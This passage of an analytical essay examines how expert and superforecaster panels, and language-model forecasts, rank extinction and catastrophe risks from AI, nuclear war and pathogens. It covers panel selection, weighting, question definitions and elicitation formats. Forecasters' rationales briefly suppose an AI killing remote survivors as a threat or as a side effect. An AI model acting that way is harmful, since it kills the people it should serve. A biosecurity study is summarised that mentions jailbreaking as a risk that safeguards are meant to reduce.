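The word "expert" covers a wide range of people. Of the 14 biorisk experts who began the XPT, eight were graduate students and one was a professor. The organisers found some through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and through organisations that work on existential risk. When a reader asked about this, the institute replied that its biorisk experts were probably more worried than attendees of the Global Health Security Conference, a professional meeting in the same field. It added that it was unclear what a representative sample of biorisk experts would look like.

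The experts' closer ties to effective altruism matter only if people who attend its meetups answer differently. In the extreme case, every attendee would give a higher estimate than every non-attendee. If 42% of the panel were attendees, as among the XPT's experts, only about 14% of non-attendees would give estimates above the panel's median. If 9% were attendees, as among the superforecasters, about 45% of non-attendees would. The real effect must be smaller because the two groups' answers surely overlap.

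Recruiting from one community can also change the order of the hazards if its members worry about some more than others. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results, had expected effective altruists to give low estimates for nuclear extinction, as Ord did. The reader was surprised that the nuclear experts' median was more than five times Ord's figure. If the reader was right about effective altruists, they would tend to rank AI and engineered pathogens higher and nuclear war lower. The nuclear experts' answers suggest that this tendency is weak or that few of them shared it.

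About half of the XPT's experts dropped out, which in effect selected the panel a second time. Half of the biorisk experts who completed the opening survey did not complete the closing one. Williams found the same changes between the surveys among people who had answered both, so dropout did not explain the changes. The people who stayed may still have differed from those who left.

Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title in a 2015 study or in later tournaments, mostly by forecasting geopolitical and economic events a few months ahead. Forecasters picked in other ways might give different answers about AI. Another commenter on the announcement noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team, and the Metaculus community had done very well in a public forecasting contest in 2023, and that both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The commenter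 conceded that the sample was tiny and that the best-known winners came from overlapping social circles.

In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Karger which group deserved more trust. He declined to choose and recommended that people who use the forecasts try both sets of numbers to see whether their conclusion changes. As an example, Rodriguez mentioned Matt Clancy's study of whether the returns to scientific research are positive, in which the results depended heavily on whose estimates Clancy used.

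### Weighting people by how well they predict others

Organisers can also give some panel members more weight than others. One way is to use reciprocal scores, which in the XPT measured how well people predicted other participants' answers. Hadshar reported the medians of the top-scoring fifth of each group. For extinction by AI before 2100, the median was 0.088% among the 16 top-scoring superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the five top-scoring AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. Selecting the top scorers reduced the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' from eight to less than three.

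Selecting top scorers for only one hazard would distort a ranking. The top-scoring AI experts' 0.24% is below the nuclear experts' 0.55%, but that is not enough to rank nuclear war above AI, because the nuclear figure includes low scorers, and people with high scores gave lower estimates for every source of risk. A fair ranking would also need the top scorers' answers on nuclear war and pathogens. With groups as small as five, each median would again be one person's estimate.

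A more basic objection is that superforecasters outscored experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar noted that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know one another's views.

Participants with low estimates may also get higher reciprocal scores because people often assume that others think much as they do. A participant who wrongly assumes this and puts the risk at 0.4% will still predict the superforecasters' median well, while one who puts it at 20% will predict both medians badly. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate how worried others were, which lowers their reciprocal scores whether or not they are right about AI.

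There is some evidence that people with high reciprocal scores also forecast short-term events better, which is a reason to give their forecasts extra weight. Nobody has shown that they also forecast events 80 years away better.

### Weighting people by test questions

Risk analysts in other fields often weight experts with the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. It scores experts on seed questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. An expert answers each question with three values, chosen so that the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below them. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the true answer 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time if the expert is well calibrated.

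The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits those shares. Let *p*ᵢ be the expected share for each interval and *s*ᵢ the actual share over *N* seed questions. The analyst first calculates the mismatch:

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

*I* is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For a well-calibrated expert, 2*N* × *I* roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how far such counts differ from their expected values by chance. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

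The information score measures how precise the expert's answers are by comparing them with a flat distribution over the whole range that the panel considered possible, so vague answers score low. The analyst multiplies the calibration and information scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the careful expert, the truth falls below the 5% value once, above the 95% value once, and in each of the two middle intervals four times, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. For the overconfident expert, the truth falls below the 5% value three times, above the 95% value three times, and in each middle interval twice, which gives a score of about 0.002. Even if the overconfident expert's information score is three times as high, the careful expert gets about 150 times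 the weight.

There are no seed questions about extinction itself. Analysts could ask about related subjects, such as the size of nuclear arsenals or the spread of past epidemics, but answering these well may take different skills from judging whether a disaster would kill everyone. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advised organisers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. That procedure identifies people who are good at forecasting less than a year ahead.

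Very small probabilities are even harder to test. In the Rodriguez and Harris episode, Karger pointed out that if people forecast events with a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none will happen, so nobody will learn whether those who said 1% were worse than those who said one in a million. Distinguishing even moderately small probabilities takes many questions. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 5% chance that none happens. At 0.01%, the probability superforecasters gave for extinction by an engineered pathogen, the same test would take about 30,000 events.

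### The forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

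| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they were not better forecasters in general. They also expected green technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. One reading is that the experts expected faster change in both fields and were more accurate only where it happened.

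The groups were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both clearly beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute explained that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. These are poor questions for identifying people who can foresee an unprecedented disaster, and accuracy on them had no clear relation to people's estimates of existential risk.

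The superforecasters were wrong about the pace of AI, but that doesn't mean the experts' 3% for extinction is right. The closing survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even under this shared assumption, the superforecasters' median was only a sixth of the experts', so most of the disagreement was about what advanced AI would do to people.

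AI was first on the superforecasters' list of extinction risks, so a higher estimate would not change its rank there. But on their list of catastrophic risks, AI was at 2.13% and nuclear war at 4%, so doubling the AI estimate would put AI first.

More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

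### A newer panel

The XPT's forecasts date from October 2022. The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. In wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100, using the same threshold of 10% of all people. The XPT's AI experts had given 5% and 12%.

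AI experts' estimates therefore more than halved over four years in which AI advanced faster than forecasters had expected. But LEAP is a different panel, and the medians alone don't show whether experts became less worried or the institute recruited people who already were. To measure a change of mind, the institute would have to ask the same people the same question again.

Superforecasters are sometimes more worried than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question about smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62%, and the public 35%.

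The same wave showed how much an expert's ranking can depend on the expected speed of AI progress. The experts considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The institute also divided each expert's AI estimate by their estimate for catastrophes from all causes. The median share was about 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one.

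LEAP did not ask for separate estimates of the risk from nuclear war or pandemics, so these shares limit the possible rankings but do not give a full one. If the causes do not overlap, a hazard with 67% of the total risk must come first, while one with 30% could come third. A panel that expects slow AI progress could therefore rank a different hazard first than a panel that expects rapid progress, even if both agreed about what AI would do in each case.

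### Language models as judges

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median answer of four leading models. The institute argued that such models can answer far more questions than people can, do not tire, and can revise their forecasts as news arrives. One of them had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July 2026. That record has the same limitation as the superforecasters' own, because it comes from questions that have already resolved.

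AIRO's first forecasts were more pessimistic than LEAP's experts. They also resembled an older set of answers, as the table of catastrophe forecasts shows.

| Catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | XPT experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 | AIRO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12% | 5% | 12.3% |
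| From any cause, by 2100 | 20% | 10% | 19% |

For 2050 and 2100, the language models' estimates were much closer to those of the XPT's experts than to those of the experts surveyed that summer. The XPT's results had been public since 2023, so the models' training data may well have included them. The match does not prove that the models copied those results, because they could have produced similar figures another way.

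AIRO has a selection problem of its own. The institute chose the models by their scores on an index of general capability, with one model per family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, so two companies had trained all four. Their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. With only four answers, replacing one model could noticeably move the median, which is the average of the middle two.

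A much larger panel of models gave more uniform answers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The question came word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Kauk asked every model five times at each reasoning setting it offered. At default settings, the models' median was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 0% and 70%.

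Kauk argued that the models are not independent judges, which would make their close agreement less impressive. Their answers probably reflect their training data, including published polls of experts, and the choices developers made when aligning them. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Counting 241 models as 241 independent judges would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, averaging all 241 would reduce the error only about as much as averaging two independent judges.

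Some results do not look like simple repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considered it possible that capable models have some information about their own abilities, but noted that price is an imperfect measure of capability. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but no higher. The closer agreement might reflect better information or just more shared training data. Letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates, though it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave.

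An organiser who averages language models' estimates with those of expert panels may be counting the same experts twice, once directly and once through the models' training data. The double counting could affect some hazards more than others, because experts and commentators have published far more estimates for AI than for supervolcanoes. Kauk suggested testing whether the models' estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If models trained this way still produced an estimate of about 10%, that figure would depend less on the polls.

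## How the outcome, the date and the list of hazards are defined

Changing the question a panel is asked can reorder the hazards even if no panellist changes their mind. The XPT shows this because the same superforecasters gave probabilities for two outcomes and three dates. The table lists their medians, as Hadshar reported them. The pathogen figures cover only 2100 and come from the closing survey.

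| Hazard | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | – | – | 1% | – | – | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |
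| Any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

Non-anthropogenic causes are natural events such as asteroid impacts.

The superforecasters' estimates in the table produce three different rankings of AI, nuclear war and non-anthropogenic causes, depending on the outcome and the date. For extinction by 2030, nuclear war comes first, non-anthropogenic causes second and AI last. For extinction by 2050 or 2100, AI comes first, nuclear war second and non-anthropogenic causes last. For catastrophe, nuclear war ranks above AI at all three dates.

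### From catastrophe to extinction

A hazard's chance of causing extinction is roughly its chance of causing a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that such a catastrophe kills almost everyone. Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough value for the chance of extinction given a catastrophe, though it need not match what any one forecaster believed. For 2100, this ratio is about 18% for AI, 9% for non-anthropogenic causes, 1.9% for nuclear war, 1.3% for engineered pathogens and 0.2% for natural pathogens. The superforecasters' median for a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice their median for an AI catastrophe, but the ratio for AI was nearly ten times the ratio for nuclear war, so AI leads the extinction list by a factor of five.

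The specialists' medians give a 25% chance of extinction after an AI catastrophe and about a 7% chance after a nuclear one. Their estimates of this chance differed from the superforecasters' more for nuclear war than for AI.

The teams' written rationales help explain why AI scored so much higher. One team compared the threshold of 5,000 survivors with the two million people in the Sahara and the roughly ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another argued that nuclear weapons and pathogens could kill most of humanity by striking cities, but that isolated groups would survive and become harder to reach. An AI might kill even those groups, either on purpose, because it saw people as a threat, or as a side effect of something else. One team gave the example of an AI that lowered atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding. Sceptics replied that an AI would have little reason to search every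 island and jungle village. The order of the extinction list therefore depends partly on whether the most remote people on Earth would survive.

Forecasters on Metaculus drew the same contrast using a lower threshold for near-extinction, a 95% fall in population, which would leave about 400 million people alive. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), by the Metaculus user Tamay, they gave a nuclear catastrophe a 5% chance of going that far and an AI catastrophe 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%. The AI estimate had fallen from 68%, when 226 people had answered, to 45%, when 241 had. But even the bottom of the AI range is well above the figure for a nuclear catastrophe.

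### Choosing the death toll

Engineered and natural pathogens change places twice as the death toll rises. The table combines the medians that Williams reported for three thresholds.

| Outcome | Superforecasters: engineered | Superforecasters: natural | Biorisk experts: engineered | Biorisk experts: natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1% of people die | 4% | 3.63% | 10.25% | 8.14% |
| More than 10% of people die | 0.8% | 1% | 3% | 0.85% |
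| Extinction | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters ranked engineered pathogens first at the 1% threshold, second at 10% and first at extinction. The reversal at 10% may be an accident, since participants debated only the 1% question and the difference between estimates of 0.8% and 1% is small. Their ratio of more than five to one at extinction is harder to dismiss. Biorisk experts ranked engineered pathogens first at every threshold, and the lead grew from a quarter to a hundredfold.

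The threshold also determines what evidence forecasters can use. Epidemics have killed more than 1% of humanity before, so the XPT's teams could start from a historical rate. They most often put it at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100, and then lowered it because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health. Human extinction has no historical rate to start from. The 1% question can also be more useful. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which treated the XPT's forecasts as the best available on future biological disasters, quoted the 1% question. A pandemic that killed 80 million people would matter a great deal to anyone weighing the benefits of research against its harms, even though humanity would survive.

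A ranking compiled from studies with different thresholds can mislead. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines a nuclear catastrophe as one in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people, and covers the period to 2045. The XPT's threshold, 10% of humanity, is about 80 times as high. A list that took nuclear war from that study and AI from the XPT would push nuclear war up the ranking only because its threshold is lower.

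The broadest outcome, Ord's existential catastrophe, is the hardest to put into a forecasting question. The Forecasting Research Institute at first wanted a definition close to Ord's for its later study of disagreement about AI. In a comment collected in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, the institute's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, said the team had struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A count of survivors is much easier to judge, but it leaves out every future in which people survive but don't control their own affairs. If AI is more likely than nuclear war to lead to such futures, a ranking by extinction understates AI's lead over nuclear war in existential risk.

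### How risk grows over time

The ranking changes with the date because the superforecasters expected some risks to grow much faster than others. The table shows the approximate yearly risk for each period in chances per million, calculated by subtracting each extinction median from the one for the next date and dividing by the number of years between them.

| Hazard | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
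|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.1 | 15 | 70 |
| Nuclear war | 1.3 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The figures for non-anthropogenic causes barely change, which makes sense because there is no reason to expect more asteroids in 2080 than in 2025. The yearly risk from nuclear war rises about tenfold and the risk from AI more than 500-fold. AI is last on the 2030 list because the superforecasters did not expect it to be able to kill everyone by then.

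The superforecasters also underestimated how fast AI would improve, so their 2030 ranking is the least reliable of the three. Their probability for AI would have to be ten times as high to equal the one for nuclear war. But the XPT's AI experts gave a median probability of 0.02% for extinction by AI before 2030, which is 200 times the superforecasters' figure for AI and 20 times their figure for nuclear war.

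By the same calculation, the superforecasters' yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe stays between 0.04% and 0.07% throughout, yet their yearly chance of extinction from nuclear war grows tenfold. Perhaps they expected future arsenals to be much more destructive. Or they may have written down a very small number for 2030 without checking it against their forecast for catastrophe, in which case this carelessness explains part of the change in ranking between 2030 and 2050.

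The two groups disagreed partly about how soon a disaster would come, so their forecasts are closer when the deadline is later than 2100. In the closing survey, the questions that assumed artificial general intelligence by 2070 covered both 2100 and 2200. Between those dates, the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3% and the experts' from 6% to 7%, so the experts' median fell from six times the superforecasters' to little more than twice.

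The definition of catastrophe adds a second time limit by requiring that a tenth of humanity die within five years. Climate change could kill that many people over half a century without counting as a catastrophe. Ranking hazards by their probability of catastrophe therefore favours sudden ones over slow ones, whatever the final number of deaths.

### Splitting and merging hazards

Organisers also choose how finely to divide the list. The XPT asked separately about natural and engineered pathogens, which came third and fourth for catastrophe by 2100, at 1% and 0.8%. Hadshar added them together as biological risk, which at 1.8% is close behind AI's 2.13%. When the two are listed separately, AI is well ahead of both.

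According to Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion*, the question about non-anthropogenic causes explicitly excluded natural pathogens. If the organisers had grouped natural pathogens with the other natural causes, the total for catastrophe would have been about 1.05% instead of 0.05%, and natural causes would have moved from last place to third, ahead of engineered pathogens.

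Splitting a hazard can lower its rank, just as merging hazards can raise it, without any change in the superforecasters' beliefs. If the organisers had split nuclear war into three equally likely conflicts, each would have had about 1.3%, and AI would have topped the catastrophe list. If they had split AI equally between accidents and deliberate misuse, each half would have had just under 1.1%, and a merged row for pathogens would have taken second place.

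The rows in a list of hazards should match the decisions readers have to make, so no division suits every purpose. A health ministry has good reason to combine natural and engineered pathogens, because vaccines and disease surveillance help against both. An agency that regulates the sale of synthetic DNA needs a separate row for engineered pathogens.

Hadshar's table has no figure for climate change or environmental degradation, although *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, names both alongside nuclear weapons and AI. The table also has no row for other or unknown causes.

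### Why detail raises estimates

People usually give a category a different probability when someone breaks it into parts, and the arithmetic so far doesn't account for this. The 2008 Oxford survey's report called the effect unpacking bias. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had proposed an explanation, support theory, in 1994.

In support theory, people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability that *A* rather than *B* is true is *A*'s share of the support:

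*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

If *A* consists of two separate possibilities, *A*₁ and *A*₂, the theory holds that

*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*₁) + *s*(*A*₂)

Naming the parts of a category reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Those who judged natural causes as a whole said 58% on average. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates of 22%, 18% and 33% added up to 73%.

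A similar effect could reorder the XPT's catastrophe list. Pathogens, already split into two parts, would overtake AI if a more detailed breakdown raised their total by a factor of 1.18, from 1.8% to 2.13%. Nobody has shown that the students' factor of 1.26 applies to superforecasters judging rare disasters, and trained forecasters may resist the bias better. Still, the gap is small enough that an organiser could close it by describing pathogens in more detail than AI. Nuclear war's lead over AI is harder to reverse, since AI's total would have to rise by a factor of almost 1.9.

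Merging or splitting hazards after a survey therefore has a different effect from doing so before it. Hadshar's 1.8% is the sum of two separate answers. Support theory predicts that the figure would have been lower if the organisers had asked about all pathogens in a single question.

### One disaster with two causes

Forecasters who worry about AI often fear that it could cause a catastrophe through other hazards on the list. When the XPT's teams discussed how AI could do this, they named pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* considers nuclear war, pathogens and greenhouse gases as means by which AI might cause extinction. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* discusses military AI both as a catastrophic risk in itself and as something that could make nuclear war more likely. An organiser has to decide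 how to classify such combined disasters.

The invented example below shows how much can depend on that decision. In it, everyone agrees on the probability of each of five separate ways a catastrophe could happen.

| Route to catastrophe | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 2.0% |
| A pathogen made with AI | 1.5% |
| A pathogen in which AI plays no part | 1.2% |
| AI, without nuclear weapons or pathogens | 0.6% |
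| Nuclear war triggered by AI | 0.4% |
| Total | 5.7% |

Suppose also that the combined disasters need both hazards, so that the war triggered by AI would not have happened without AI and could not have killed so many people without nuclear weapons. Four reasonable rules then put the hazards in four different orders.

| Rule | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.2% | AI, nuclear war, pathogens |
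| Last cause | 0.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% | Pathogens, nuclear war, AI |
| Risk removed | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.7% | Pathogens, AI, nuclear war |
| Shapley share | 1.55% | 2.2% | 1.95% | Nuclear war, pathogens, AI |

Under the first-cause rule, a disaster counts toward whatever started it, so both routes that combine AI with another hazard count toward AI. Under the last-cause rule, it counts toward whatever kills people directly. Under the risk-removed rule, each hazard's figure is the amount by which the total risk would fall if that hazard did not exist. The 1.5% risk from pathogens made with AI then counts in full toward both AI and pathogens, because removing either hazard would prevent those disasters. The three hazards' figures add up to 7.6%, although the total risk is 5.7%.

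The Shapley share, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting. The calculation starts from a world with none of the three hazards, adds them one at a time, and credits each with the risk that appears when it is added. Because the credit depends on the order, it is averaged over all six possible orders. A pathogen made with AI requires two of the hazards, so its risk appears when the second is added. Each of the two is second in half of the orders, so each receives half of that risk, or 0.75%. AI also receives half of the 0.4% risk from wars it triggers and all of the 0.6% it causes by other means, for a total of 1.55%.

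At least one forecasting site uses a simple version of this idea. The rules of the prediction market *Which of these disasters will strike the world next?* split a disaster started by AI equally between AI and the main source of harm to people, if that source is on the list. This equal split is the Shapley share when a disaster has exactly two causes and needs both.

The rules suit different uses. Planners who stock vaccines or build shelters need to know the last cause, because a vaccine works the same way whether or not a machine designed the virus. Someone deciding whether to regulate AI wants to know how much risk regulation would remove. The risk-removed rule gives the closest estimate, although no regulation removes a hazard completely. Its figures don't belong in a pie chart, because they need not add up to the total risk. Shapley shares do add up, but they are designed to divide the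 risk fairly among hazards, which few policymakers have asked for.

Conditional forecasts can estimate how much of a risk could be removed without requiring anyone to imagine a world without AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They put it at 0.4%, about two thirds lower, if AI companies also adopted measures against jailbreaking (using prompts to get around a model's restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A conventional list would put all of this risk under pathogens, even though one of the two safeguards is a change to AI systems. The forecast doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes, because the experts considered both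 together.

The XPT's nuclear question used a test close to the risk-removed rule. Nuclear weapons counted as the cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without them, and deaths in a nuclear winter counted too. A nuclear war triggered by AI would therefore belong under nuclear war, but the teams also treated it as an AI catastrophe in their rationales.

If the superforecasters had applied this test to every hazard, their estimates for nuclear war and engineered pathogens would include all the extinctions that AI caused by those means. Those two estimates total only 0.084%, so at least 0.296 percentage points of AI's 0.38% would have to come from something else, such as technologies not yet invented. That is possible, but many forecasters mentioned pathogens when they explained their AI estimates. A simpler explanation is that they counted AI-made pathogens under AI and left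 them out of their pathogen estimates. If such pathogens made up half of AI's 0.38%, which the published medians do not rule out, a list that used the last-cause rule would put engineered pathogens first for extinction.

### When the parts do not match the whole

Organisers can check whether forecasts are consistent by comparing the sum of the probabilities for each hazard with the forecast for all causes. If the hazards don't overlap and the list is complete, the sum should be slightly more than the chance of at least one disaster. In the XPT, the superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from five hazards add up to 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause, which the organisers asked about separately, was 1%.

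Most of the 0.53% gap between the superforecasters' total and the sum of their figures for the listed hazards probably comes from the use of medians. The gap therefore doesn't show that they saw a 0.53% risk from causes not on the list, which would put unknown causes above AI. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk at 1%. One assigns 0.9% to AI, another assigns 0.9% to nuclear war and the third assigns 0.9% to pathogens, and each assigns 0.05% to each of the other two hazards. The median for every hazard is 0.05%, so the medians add up to 0.15%, even though each forecaster's own estimates add up to 1%.

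Means do not have this problem. Grilo's analysis of the forecasts from all XPT participants, including the experts, shows how much difference this makes. Grilo converted the forecasts to yearly risks and left out answers of exactly zero.

| Yearly extinction risk | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear war | 0.00128% | 0.0208% |
| Non-anthropogenic causes | 0.00006% | 0.0084% |
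| Sum of the three | 0.0142% | 0.149% |
| Any cause | 0.0287% | 0.165% |

The three medians add up to half of the median for any cause, while the three means add up to 90% of the mean. The remaining tenth has to cover pathogens, which Grilo's data did not include, and everything the organisers left out. These answers leave little room for a large unknown risk, though a few very worried people can raise a mean considerably.

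The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe by 2100 from individual hazards add up to 7.98%, close to their median of 9.05% for the total risk. The match is much closer than for extinction, probably in part because the answers about catastrophe were less skewed. On extinction, a few forecasters gave figures thousands of times higher than others did.

Metaculus's Ragnarök series has the opposite problem. Its questions ask forecasters to assume that a global catastrophe, defined almost as in the XPT, occurs, and to give the chance that a particular hazard is responsible. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asked separately for the overall chance of a catastrophe, which 398 forecasters put at 35%. If every catastrophe had exactly one cause, the hazards' shares should add up to 100%. By one count they came to about 150%, and on another occasion they were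 as follows.

| Cause, if a catastrophe occurs | Chance |
|---|---|
| AI | 34% |
| Nuclear war | 30% |
| Biotechnology or engineered organisms | 27% |
| Other risks | 21% |
| Natural pandemics | 11% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% |
| Sum | 132% |

Medians can't explain an excess like this, because adding the medians of small, skewed shares usually gives a total that is too low. The excess arises partly because different people answered each question. A later copy of the AI question on Metaculus had 468 forecasters, while the question about "other risks" had 33 when Tamay's page recorded it at 20.6%. People who choose to forecast a hazard may be those who take it most seriously. The site's scoring does not penalise a group for inconsistent answers across questions, and the questions will not close until 2100.

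Support theory predicts that the shares will add up to more than 100% even if the same people answer every question. Each question compares one named hazard with all the unnamed others, which people tend to underrate. Suppose seven hazards each have a support of 1. The other six should together have a support of 6, but lumped together as "something else" they might have only 4. Each hazard then gets 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, and the seven shares add up to 140%.

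The hazards' shares can also add up to more than 100% without any mistake, because the same future can count towards more than one hazard. The world could suffer a nuclear catastrophe in the 2030s and an engineered pandemic in the 2060s, or a single war could be due to both AI and nuclear weapons.

The order of the hazards depends on which explanation is right. If people overrated every hazard by the same factor, dividing each share by 1.32 corrects the list and leaves AI first with 26%. But the extra 32 points might all come from forecasters counting twice the disasters in which AI used nuclear weapons or pathogens. In that case, counting those disasters only under AI would keep it first with 34%. Counting them only under the weapons or pathogens used would leave AI with 2%, in last place behind nanotechnology.

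## How answers are elicited and combined into one number

After organisers choose the panel, hazards, outcome and date, they must decide how people should state probabilities and how to combine the answers. When the XPT's organisers surveyed the public, changing how they asked the question shifted the median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI by a factor of 600,000.

### Percentages against odds

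According to the XPT's working paper, the survey covered 912 college graduates. The organisers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and asked about the same risks as in the tournament. The public's median answers in percentages fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this made him wonder whether the organisers had learned anything from the tournament that random people on the internet could not have told them.

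In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the probability of each risk by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| Median answer for 2100 | In percentages | In odds, after the examples | Ratio |
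|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median estimates for extinction from AI and from all causes were both almost six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. The AI median was 40% of the all-cause median in percentages and 50% in odds, so the ratio hardly changed. If a format lowers the estimate for every hazard by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. These two medians can't show whether that happened, because extinction from all causes includes extinction from AI. A better test would compare AI with nuclear war and asteroids in both formats.

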